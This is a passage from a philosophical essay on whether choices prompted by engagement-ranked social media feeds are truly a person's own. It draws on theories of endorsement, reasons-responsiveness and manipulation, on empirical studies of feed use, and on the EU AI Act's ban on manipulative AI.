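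T. M. Scanlon mentions another possibility, that what makes a desire part of someone is how it connects with her other desires, or the place it has in her life, and not a free decision to adopt it. On this view, the joke is plausibly Alice's because it is part of her friendship with Brandon, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

These replies suggest a weaker demand, under which a person's action is her own unless she would disown it on reflection. The table shows how both demands apply to an hour of scrolling.

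| Alice's attitude to the hour | If she must actually endorse it | If she must only not disown it |
|---|---|---|
| She decided to relax with the feed and is happy to be doing so | Hers | Hers |
| She has never thought about it, and on reflection wouldn't mind | Not hers | Hers |
| She has never thought about it, and on reflection would be dismayed | Not hers | Not hers |
| She wants to stop, both at the time and on reflection | Not hers | Not hers |

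The verdicts differ only in the second row, but much ordinary scrolling probably belongs there. Nearly all habitual scrolling fails the stricter demand, but so does making tea, so failing it doesn't show a problem specific to feeds. The weaker demand is more useful because it separates an hour that Alice wouldn't mind from one that would dismay her.

Alice's answer can depend on whether she is asked about a single swipe or the whole evening. Frankfurt describes someone who idly flicks away a crumb, willingly but without caring about it at all. A single swipe on a phone is much like that. Alice might not disown any one of three hundred swipes and still be appalled by the evening they add up to. She should be asked about the whole evening, because that is what takes the place of her French.

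A deeper difficulty is that reflection can create an attitude as well as reveal one. Brown accepts psychologists' finding that people form some preferences only when asked about them. His unhappy lawyer might begin to feel frustrated only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. So there may be no fact about what Alice would say on reflection until someone asks her, and her answer may depend on how they word the question.

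### When the endorsement has to occur

Frankfurt's theory compares the desire that moves Alice as she buys the tickets with the desire she wants to be moved by at that moment. But a feed may influence both. Watson describes desires that colour a person's judgement only while they last. Alice may sincerely believe, while looking at the party photos, that she ought to get out more. If she no longer believes it by Sunday, her approval at the time was part of the mood.

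An earlier endorsement is less exposed to this, because Alice planned to learn French before she saw any photos. But she can't have endorsed buying tickets for a concert she hadn't heard of. At most, she had a general policy about such evenings. People also change their minds for good reasons. If her favourite band announced its final concert, it would be odd to hold her to a timetable she made on Monday.

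Her approval afterwards can't change what moved her, and it tends to get mixed up with how things turned out. She'll be glad she went if the band plays brilliantly and sorry she bought two tickets if Brandon falls ill, but neither reaction is about the desire she acted on.

Frankfurt argues that someone who renounces a trait and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for its persistence or for what it later makes her do, though she is still responsible for having brought it about. Similarly, if Alice decides on Sunday that she doesn't want to act on this kind of envy, her decision matters more for her next purchase than for her last one.

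The most defensible requirement is probably that when Alice acts, she endorses the desire or at least wouldn't disown it. Her attitudes before and after are evidence of whether her endorsement was more than a mood. If she approved of spontaneous nights out last month and still approves next week, whatever she thought of the band, we should take her approval that evening at face value.

### Whether feeds work against what people endorse

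All of this concerns one person and one purchase. Brown claims more broadly that current recommender systems produce, "by design", a mismatch between what people do and what they want to want.

Other writers had already accused platforms of manipulating users and causing addiction. Those who allege manipulation point to a leaked Facebook strategy document, which described using young people's activity to work out when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". If the company aimed adverts at them in those moments, it would be exploiting desires they disown. Brown thinks both complaints point to a more basic problem, which is that behavioural signals are ambiguous, as in his example of the twelve-second view. This problem doesn't depend on anyone intending to exploit users or on users being addicted. People produce the signals whether or not they endorse the desire behind them, so a system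 that relies on the signals will keep recommending whatever gets a reaction, including things its users would rather not react to.

Brown's "second-order desires" differ slightly from Frankfurt's, which are desires about one's own desires. Someone who would rather see videos of another kind has a desire about videos. Watson's distinction between what moves people and what they value fits the argument better, because behavioural signals record only what moves people. Stated in Watson's terms, the argument doesn't depend on Frankfurt's hierarchy, so the objections to the hierarchy don't affect it.

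His conclusion that feeds produce a mismatch by design is less secure, because a system that ignores what people endorse doesn't necessarily work against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one video holds viewers for 20 seconds on average and 40% of them are glad they watched it, while another holds them for 15 seconds and 80% are glad. A feed that ranks by viewing time will put the wrong one first. But if the second video held people longer than the first, the same feed would serve them well without any information about what they endorse. The harm depends on how often ranking by viewing time differs from ranking by endorsement, and that has to be measured.

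Still, Brown has a good reason to expect trouble. If some posts get their reactions by exploiting impulses that people disown, a recommender will tend to recommend them, and the viewing times won't show that people disown those impulses.

How far the argument applies also depends on which signals the recommender uses. Users usually put more thought into subscribing to a channel or marking a post "not interested" than into pausing on a video, and the scoring formula Brown quotes subtracts points for clickbait. A platform could therefore reduce the problem by changing the weights in its formula. Brown suggests going further, with surveys, feeds curated by outside organisations, or recommenders that users can instruct in ordinary conversation. He sees the main obstacle as many users ignoring the controls they already have, but notes that this may not hold for more ambitious controls.

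What people say they want can also be misleading. Alice might tell Sharely to show her French lessons and then skip them all. She may be acting on old habits she formed while using the feed, or she may never have valued French as much as the idea of being someone who speaks it. A recommender that followed only her stated wishes could serve an ideal she adopted from other people.

Even if Brown is right about Sharely, Alice's choice to buy the tickets may still be her own. A drug's effect on an addict doesn't depend on what he endorses either, and on Frankfurt's theory the willing addict's act is still his. If Alice is happy to have been moved by a wish to go out, she can likewise call her purchase her own. Brown's argument does give her a reason to complain about the feed's influence over many evenings, because it will prompt her to buy things she would later disown as readily as things she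 wouldn't, if both earn the same clicks.

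## Measuring the gap between what people do and what they want

Brown's argument leaves open how often a feed that ranks by behaviour works against what its users endorse. To find out, researchers need a record of what people did and separate evidence of what they would have chosen on reflection. Platforms have a huge amount of behavioural data but very little of this separate evidence, and a simple mathematical model shows why collecting more behavioural data doesn't make up for the lack of it.

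### An impulsive system and a reflective one

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest has nearly emptied the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. She may have loved the crisps, or she may be hoping he'll move the bowl. If the bowl held salad, he could safely refill it. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it can only observe how long they stay.

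The model splits each user into two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model counts its wishes as what the user really wants. Suppose Alice is scrolling through Sharely:

- Each post costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead.
- While system 2 is interested, a post is worth v to her on average. After each post, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing.
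- With probability p, a post appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average, Alice sees 1/(1 − q) posts before she has had enough, and each gives her v − W. She then sees another p/(1 − p) posts because system 1 keeps her there, and each costs her W. Adding these up gives

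expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, Alice sees ten useful posts on average, for a net gain of 5. The rest depends on p.

| p | Posts after she has had enough | Session length if she visits | Net value if she visits | Session length the platform observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | +5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | +4 | 11 |
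| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | +1 | 14 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 | 0 |

The last row differs because system 2 also decides whether Alice opens the app, and she stays away if a visit would leave her worse off. With these numbers, that happens once p is above 5/6, so the 19-post session never takes place. As p increases, the platform would see engagement rise steadily to 15 posts and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

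Suppose an engineer at Sharely notices that average sessions have grown from 11 posts to 14. If p has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, Alice's net value has fallen from 4 to 1. But if p is still 0.5 and q has risen to about 0.923, because the posts hold her considered interest for longer, her net value has risen to 5.5. The session lengths are the same in both cases, so the engineer can't use them to tell which one has occurred.

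Moreish content can sometimes be good for people, because posts that appeal to system 1 may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, Alice's net value rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9. Ranking by engagement would help her at first and harm her later.

The model assumes that system 2's wishes are the real ones, so it can't settle the dispute about why a higher desire should count as more truly Alice's. It also assumes that she can predict her own behaviour well enough to stay away when a visit isn't worthwhile.

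Engagement can be a poor guide to what people want even when they never act on impulse. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that offers two items at a time to users who always pick the option they value most. Everyone likes popular items fairly well. A few people love niche items, but most would rather have nothing than a niche item. If the people who love niche items are rare enough, showing two popular items produces the most engagement, because a click on an item someone loves counts the same as a click on one they like fairly well.

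A platform in this model could instead pair a popular item with a niche one until it learns the user's taste. For platforms that give enough weight to future visits, this raises the value users get by 51–54% and reduces engagement by about 1% or less. If French lessons are Alice's niche item, she might endorse every click she makes and still never see the lessons, even though she would value them most.

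### Setting tomorrow's limit today

One way to find out what people want on reflection is to let them decide in advance, away from the feed. For *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment in 2020 in which 1,933 American adults installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people were restricting their future use. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group set limits. Over twelve weeks, the group's use was 22 minutes a day, or 16%, lower than the control group's. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wanted.

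In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day (39%). Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using these apps is partly a self-reinforcing habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this effect out of their model.

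Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the 22 minutes is a measured effect. The use added by self-control problems also varied widely between people, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. If Alice is one of them, her scrolling may well pass the endorsement check.

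The experiment is weaker evidence about recommender systems in particular. It covered all use of these apps, including reading messages and browsing the web, and people can spend too long on a feed that no algorithm has ranked. It also predates much of the growth in short videos. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, so a button offered without explanation would probably have had less effect.

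Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones in future, which makes the model of Kleinberg and colleagues look optimistic. If Alice makes the same mistake, she may keep visiting after p has passed 5/6 because she expects each visit to be short. The platform would then see the 19-post sessions but could not tell from its data that she was worse off.

People can overuse something and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across American social media users. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide Americans with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, after subtracting what people pay.

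### Asking users about their own feeds

Time limits measure how much people want to use a feed, but not which posts they want to see there. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets together and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

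Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the algorithm to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

These results count against the strongest reading of Brown's claim, because users judged the engagement-based feed as a whole to be no worse than a chronological one. But they didn't judge it much better either, even though people used it more. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also found an increase in engagement when they randomly assigned X users to one feed or the other for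 seven weeks in 2023. Usage alone would suggest a clearer preference for the algorithm than users expressed when Milli and colleagues asked them.

The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, since people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. Milli and colleagues also left out adverts, so their audit provides no evidence about posts like the one that led Alice to buy her tickets.

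A later study, which asked users about their values instead of tweets, reached a harsher conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a survey of 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. Researchers compared the answers with the posts in the users' feeds and found that the algorithm was more likely to have boosted a post if it conflicted with the user's values. But people can want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who values humility, for example, might want to read about a boastful politician before voting. Milli and colleagues asked a question closer to the endorsement check.

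### Giving people what they ask for

One way to measure the gap is to give people a feed that follows their stated wishes and see whether they watch what they asked for. Two projects showed that such feeds are feasible. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked people's own X feeds by values they chose, and participants could tell the result from their usual feed more often than chance. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built *Alexandria*, a browser extension that re-ranks X by any combination of 78 values, and tested it in studies with 12 and 257 people. They found that users' needs varied enough to require a large selection of values.

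Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) also looked at viewing, in a ten-day field study of *Compass*, an extension for YouTube Shorts. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension then adds and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own algorithm will recommend videos that match what users wrote.

All 15 participants could write preferences, but only some received prompts while scrolling and had their feeds adjusted automatically. The others had to remember to update their preferences and start each adjustment themselves. With automatic help, content that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of their feeds and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% without it. So people with this help mostly watched what they had asked for, which is some reason to think that Alice would watch her French lessons.

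The study was very small, though, and the gap may have narrowed partly because some users brought their stated preferences closer to their habits. *Compass* suggests new preferences based on what people have been watching, and users with prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times each on average.

*Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 3,000 American Facebook users. The news pages they followed were, on average, more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. The researchers showed some of them a list of popular outlets, with a button to follow or unfollow each one. Of this group, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one outlet without any new information, payment or encouragement.

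The changes brought the pages people followed closer to their stated preferences and lasted through the final survey four weeks later. By then these users also reported more trust in and satisfaction with the news they saw on Facebook. A group that received information about the outlets' reliability but no list of buttons made no detectable changes.

Participants said they had mostly followed pages passively, after suggestions from friends and the platform. Following a page may therefore be weaker evidence of what someone wants than it appears, even though it seems more deliberate than pausing on a video. If Sharely gave more weight to the accounts Alice follows, it might still be relying on choices she barely made.

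To test whether people changed their pages only to please the researchers, Braghieri and colleagues had one group withdraw the researchers' access to their list of pages before making changes, and asked for access again afterwards. This group behaved much like a group the researchers could observe throughout.

Some new feeds are designed for other goals. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with the aim of reducing polarisation. A ranking could do that without giving users any more of what they want.

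### When stated wishes mislead

People's stated wishes can be ill-informed. Participants in Braghieri and colleagues' experiment judged the political slant of news pages fairly well but their reliability much less accurately. Someone who wants reliable news may therefore ask for an unreliable page. When the researchers gave people information about reliability along with the list of buttons, they switched to more reliable pages.

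People can also idealise their wishes, because they like to give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to avoid this in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a news feed for a fictional person. The participants' feeds had more reliable sources than one built for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying. But people choosing for someone else may consider what that person ought to read, which is often more high-minded than what they would want for themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people whose wishes and behaviour matched.

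Even an honest, well-informed wish may not be admirable. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. That may be a reason not to build such a feed, but it doesn't show that people didn't really want it.

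Behaviour is sometimes better evidence of what people want than their survey answers. Suppose a survey asks Alice what she wants from Sharely, and she lists French, news and live music. She doesn't mention her nephew, because the question made her think about topics, but she looks at every photo of him within minutes and would be upset to miss one. Sen wanted economists to look beyond people's choices, but he didn't suggest ignoring those choices.

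Some of the best evidence of a gap comes from behaviour. People set limits on their phone use, offered to pay for those limits, and unfollowed pages when given an easy way to do so. These acts differ from a twelve-second pause because people had time to consider the alternatives. This suggests that having a real opportunity to reflect matters more than whether the evidence comes from words or acts.

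Advance choices can go wrong too. When Alice sets a thirty-minute limit on Monday, she can't know that a friend will be posting from hospital on Wednesday. Some participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment could extend a limit after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait lets people make exceptions for good reasons while preventing many of the extensions they would regret.

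### User controls and who uses them

Brown argues that a recommender designed to serve what users endorse could hardly avoid asking them. Platforms can do this in several ways, but according to Barua and colleagues' review of earlier research, each has run into difficulties:

- Surveys in the feed ask too rarely, and too generally, to reveal much about one person.
- Buttons such as "not interested" apply to single posts, and users can't easily tell what effect they have.
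- Some platforms, such as Bluesky, let users build their own feeds or choose feeds that others have made. Only a small fraction of users ever build one.
- Feeds that users instruct in words allow more precise requests, but people often find it hard to describe what they want, and forget to update the instructions.

More detailed controls might help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much their searches, clicks and friends' activity should count, and a setting for how far back the system should look. The participants wanted this kind of influence, but their enthusiasm in an interview is weak evidence that they would use such controls at home.

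How much people use a control seems to depend heavily on whether anyone prompts them.

| Control | How people came to use it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limits (Allcott and colleagues) | Researchers guided them through it | 89% set limits |
| List of news pages (Braghieri and colleagues) | It appeared during a survey | 71% changed at least one page |
| Written preferences (Barua and colleagues) | Prompts appeared while they scrolled | 11.5 revisions per person in ten days |
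| Written preferences (Barua and colleagues) | They had to remember it themselves | 0.14 revisions per person in ten days |

By contrast, Allcott and colleagues note that most major platforms and devices already offer time limits, but people rarely use them, partly because the limits are buried in settings menus. Apple's and Google's versions also let users override a limit immediately. So users who ignore a control may still be unhappy with their feeds. However, the high figures come from studies, where people may be more willing to try things than in ordinary life. Even study participants can lose interest. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week.

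### Training a feed by refusing to watch

Alice could also try to train Sharely by ignoring posts she doesn't want to see again. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead she would need to look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a post, system 1 determines for how long, and the platform tries to maximize engagement.

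Suppose party photos hold Alice's attention for longer, but she gets more out of French lessons. Let r(photo) and r(lesson) be what each is worth to her. In the hardest case, so many other users want photos that the platform shows photos by default. If Alice always looks, she gets r(photo) each time. If she refuses to look at a photo, she gets nothing from that post, but her refusal distinguishes her from those users, and the platform shows her lessons from then on.

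Whether refusing pays depends on how much she cares about later posts. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to the next post compared with the present one. She should refuse if γ × r(lesson) is greater than r(photo). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of posts she takes into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(lesson) / (r(lesson) − r(photo))

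If a lesson is worth 10 and a photo 8, Alice needs a horizon of more than 5 posts. If a photo is worth 9.5, she needs more than 20. The closer photos are in value to lessons, the more patience she needs, although she also loses less each time she gives in. If her horizon is too short, she looks at every photo, and the platform has no reason to show her anything else.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes a little effort, because Alice can send the message without refusing every photo. Suppose photos hold her attention twice as long as lessons, a photo is worth 8, and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1. The horizon she needs then falls from 5 posts to 3.5.

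Alice has to look only five posts ahead, but her situation in the model is an easy one. The platform already has accurate information about how each type of user behaves, so it interprets a single refusal correctly. A real platform might need many refusals before it changed what it showed her. Her reflective side also has full control over whether she starts watching each post, but on a feed where the next video starts by itself, she may not get the chance to decide.

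## Checking whether the person acted for reasons of their own

The endorsement check compares what Alice does with what she wants, either at the time or on reflection. Other theories compare what she does with the reasons for and against doing it. On these theories, an act can be her own even if she has no view about the desire behind it, as long as she is responding to reasons.

### Responding to reasons

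The best-known theory of this kind comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people control what they do when they grasp the relevant reasons for acting one way or another (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). To test this, Fischer and Ravizza take the process that actually led to an act and ask what it would have led to if the reasons had been different. Through that process, the person must recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and there must be at least one possible situation in which a good enough reason to do otherwise would have changed what they did.

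In the advert version of her case, Alice messages Brandon before she buys. If he had said no, or if the tickets had cost a month's rent, she would presumably have closed the page. In the one-tap version, she taps before seeing the date or the price, so neither could have stopped her.

Habits are easier to explain on this approach than on Frankfurt's. Alice has never endorsed her wish for tea when she gets home, but she would skip it if the milk had gone off. Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving, but he fails the test if he would take the drug whatever the reasons against it.

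The test is easy to pass, though. Nearly anyone scrolling through a feed would put the phone down if the kitchen caught fire. We learn more by asking how strong a reason has to be to make someone stop. If a fire would stop Alice but the French lesson she had planned for eight o'clock would not, she responds to reasons only poorly.

### Graff's two conditions

Graff bases his account of autonomy on a distinction between two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, such as the fact that a dentist could cure someone's toothache. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on. If the dentist bribed her way through dental school and can't treat anyone, a patient who goes to her for pain relief has a motivating reason but is wrong to think they have a normative one.

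Graff's first condition is that a person can, often enough, act on motivating reasons that are also normative reasons. The person doesn't have to reason consciously each time, but on reflection must be able to connect the act with the reason. Acting on an impulse one can't explain fails this condition, and so does acting on a falsehood.

Graff leaves open what makes something a normative reason. Some philosophers think it depends on what the person would want after deliberating rationally, while others think some things are worth doing regardless of what anyone wants. Leaving this open lets him avoid an old dispute, but it also means his account can't always settle a case. If a night out would do Alice good, but she wouldn't want one even after deliberating rationally, the two camps disagree about whether she has a reason to go.

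The second condition is that her decisions fit her commitments, projects and plans. Graff needs this condition because several options are often reasonable at once. Alice has good reasons both to hear a band and to study French, and someone who merely did whatever reasonable thing came up next would not be directing her own life. Once Alice commits herself to French, her reasons for studying on a free evening matter more than they did before. A vague feeling that French would be a good idea is enough for her to commit, without a theory about why languages matter more than dancing. But she must then follow the plan or knowingly give it up.

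In the advert version, Alice largely meets both conditions. A band she enjoys and an evening with Brandon are real reasons to buy tickets. The concert conflicts with her plan only if it falls on an evening she had set aside for French, and even then she loses only one evening.

### How a feed can weaken each condition

An influence can leave a person's abilities intact but put her in a situation where she is unlikely to use them well, or it can wear the abilities down. Graff combines this distinction with his two conditions to get four kinds of damage, which the table applies to Alice.

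| | Responding to reasons | Keeping to her plans |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | A false notice that only two tickets are left makes her hurry | The advert arrives while she feels left out |
| Her abilities | Heavy use makes it harder for her to concentrate and compare options | Constant comparison with friends lowers her self-esteem, so she drops plans they don't share |

Graff argues that the way these systems are trained makes such damage likely. A model rewarded for clicks and viewing time will use whatever produces them, and its training does not distinguish good reasons from irrational fears. The model also has detailed data about each user's state of mind. Human moderators can remove false posts, but to stop a model from targeting users' moods, they would have to know every user's weaknesses, which is impractical and would invade privacy.

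A feed can undermine the second condition even when everything in it is true, because moods make some reasons seem weightier than others. Graff says an influencer can induce a mood, as Sharely does with the party photos, or exploit one already there. Neither is always wrong. In an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle, someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener will feel sad enough to take their suffering seriously. In Graff's version, the listener also has limited money and has decided, after long thought, to give it to the World Wildlife Fund. If the speaker knows this and carries on, the appeal looks worse, because it makes it harder for the listener to act on a considered commitment. A feed would continue in a case like this, where a tactful friend would stop.

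A choice can also meet one of the two conditions but not the other. In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe how Duolingo, a language-learning app, sends notifications that sometimes try to make lapsed users feel guilty. If one of these gets Alice to go back to studying French, she is keeping to her plan. But if she studies only to stop feeling guilty, she isn't acting on any of her reasons for learning French.

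Graff offers his examples as illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. He acknowledges that findings on social media and self-esteem are inconclusive, possibly because people differ so much. He seems too pessimistic in thinking it would be very lucky if the reasons a feed makes prominent matched a user's own projects. Alice's interest in French also shows up in her behaviour, and a system that predicts clicks can detect it. The risk to people's plans is real but probably varies a lot from person to person.

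### Recommendations that help people act on their reasons

Recommendations can also make people more responsive to reasons. Suppose there are 300 events in Alice's city on Saturday night. She can't compare them all, and without help she might choose the first one she heard of. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to act on their interests when software filters out irrelevant options. They don't think it matters in itself that a recommendation leads someone to do something she wouldn't otherwise have done. Friends, posters and chance remarks often do the same, and much psychological research suggests that nobody's choices are free of such influences.

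How much filtering helps a person act on her own reasons depends on how the software decides what is relevant. A rental website may ask her for a maximum rent and a minimum size, then show only the flats that qualify, so it shortens the list using reasons she has given. A feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks also narrows her options, but it uses a standard she might not accept if she knew it, so only the rental website has clearly helped her act on her own reasons.

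Bonicalzi and colleagues think a system threatens autonomy when it bypasses reflection, or leads people to act on motives they would have rejected with enough time or mental energy. So the same recommendation can help one person and harm another. If Alice had been looking for something to do with Brandon, the concert advert would have saved her an hour of searching.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

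Many critics of feeds would say more simply that Sharely manipulated Alice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

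Manipulation is hidden, whereas persuasion and coercion are usually open. Persuasion offers people reasons they can assess, and coercion removes their acceptable alternatives. People who discover an influence can take it into account, but a hidden one leads them to act for reasons they can't recognise. On this view, manipulation harms people even when it benefits them. If someone secretly rid a woman of a lifelong bad habit overnight, she would be glad but would no longer understand her own behaviour.

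Susser and colleagues don't count all targeted advertising as manipulation. A banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to influence anyone covertly. It would be different if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advert appeared only to people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when they probably felt worst.

Alice's advert is closer to the psychiatrist's. She can see that it is an advert, but she can't see that it appeared because people like her click after looking at party photos. Facebook has a feature that explains why a user is seeing an advert. In an example Graff discusses, it attributes an advert for bath bombs to the user's interest in personal care but doesn't explain the timing. A similar explanation on Sharely might mention Alice's interest in live music but leave out the timing, which is what influenced her.

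### Influence that nobody intended

The definition requires an intention, and it may be hard to find anyone at Sharely who had one. Graff considers three candidates. The company might have intended to exploit Alice's mood, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, and companies' carefully controlled statements are poor evidence of them. Each employee might have worked on a small part of the system without foreseeing the result. The algorithm might have had the intention, but that claim is even more controversial.

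This is a real difficulty, but it may not last. Once Sharely's engineers see in their test results that concert adverts sell best to people who have just looked at party photos, and keep the pattern for that reason, it is much harder to say that nobody meant to use it.

Simply dropping the requirement of intention makes the definition of manipulation too broad. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes Daniel, who, because of someone else, suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a past relationship. The other person has bypassed his reasoning and influenced his desires, but has not manipulated him. Brandon's badly timed message to Alice is a similar case.

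Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, who also wrote the piece about Daniel, propose a different requirement. As Graff reports it, a behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence the person affected, or others like them, in that way. By this test, Brandon isn't manipulating Alice, since her mood played no part in his message, but Sharely may be.

Graff thinks this is an improvement but objects that nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a particular feed. The network's training still explains the general pattern, so the objection matters mainly for single cases, where an advert may have followed the party photos by coincidence.

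The philosopher Michael Klenk widens the idea of manipulation in another way, according to Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (2026). Klenk thinks people can manipulate others through carelessness, for example by spreading claims on social media without caring whether they are true.

The wrong Graff himself describes also resembles negligence, but he doesn't decide whether to call it manipulation. He holds that an influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something else justifies it. Similarly, if a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. One objection is that people often act without much autonomy anyway, because of chance events and passing moods. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a platform does wrong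 if it makes people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

His proposal avoids the search for intentions, but it requires evidence about how people would behave without the feed, and he doesn't say exactly how much risk is too much. It also doesn't answer Alice's question about her tickets. Whether the purchase was her own depends on what led her to buy them that evening, and Sharely can take an unacceptable risk with a million users while many of them still act for good reasons.

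### The EU's rule on manipulative AI

Lawmakers faced the same problem about intention when they wrote the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) break the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
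3. It does so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The techniques must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody has to have intended the distortion. The Commission also reads "purposefully" in the second condition broadly, even though the word seems to require intention. It counts techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, and says the ban covers systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". A system might, for instance, learn manipulative techniques from its training data. However, according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission notes that merely incidental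 manipulative behaviour may fall outside the ban.

The rule is broader than Susser and colleagues' account in that it also covers influences people notice but can't resist, but it is much narrower in that it requires significant harm. *Recital 29*, on the European Commission's website, mentions important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

The guidelines are fairly permissive about recommenders. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that they treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if these are based on transparent algorithms and users' preferences. Sharely's feed is hardly transparent to Alice, but that alone doesn't make it illegal. The advert would also have to impair her ability to make an informed decision, and two concert tickets are not a significant harm. A lender whose system offered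 people expensive loans when they were most desperate would be much closer to breaking the law.

The guidelines are not binding. They call for a narrow reading of the bans because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported early in 2026 that none had announced any action, so it is unclear how strictly they will apply the rule to feeds.

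### Whether agency belongs to the user

All these accounts treat Alice and Sharely as separate, with one affecting the other. Relational theorists question that starting point. Milder versions of their view hold that people can govern themselves only with support from others and from society. Susser and colleagues accept this, as do Rubel and colleagues. On this milder view, it still makes sense to ask whether an act was Alice's.

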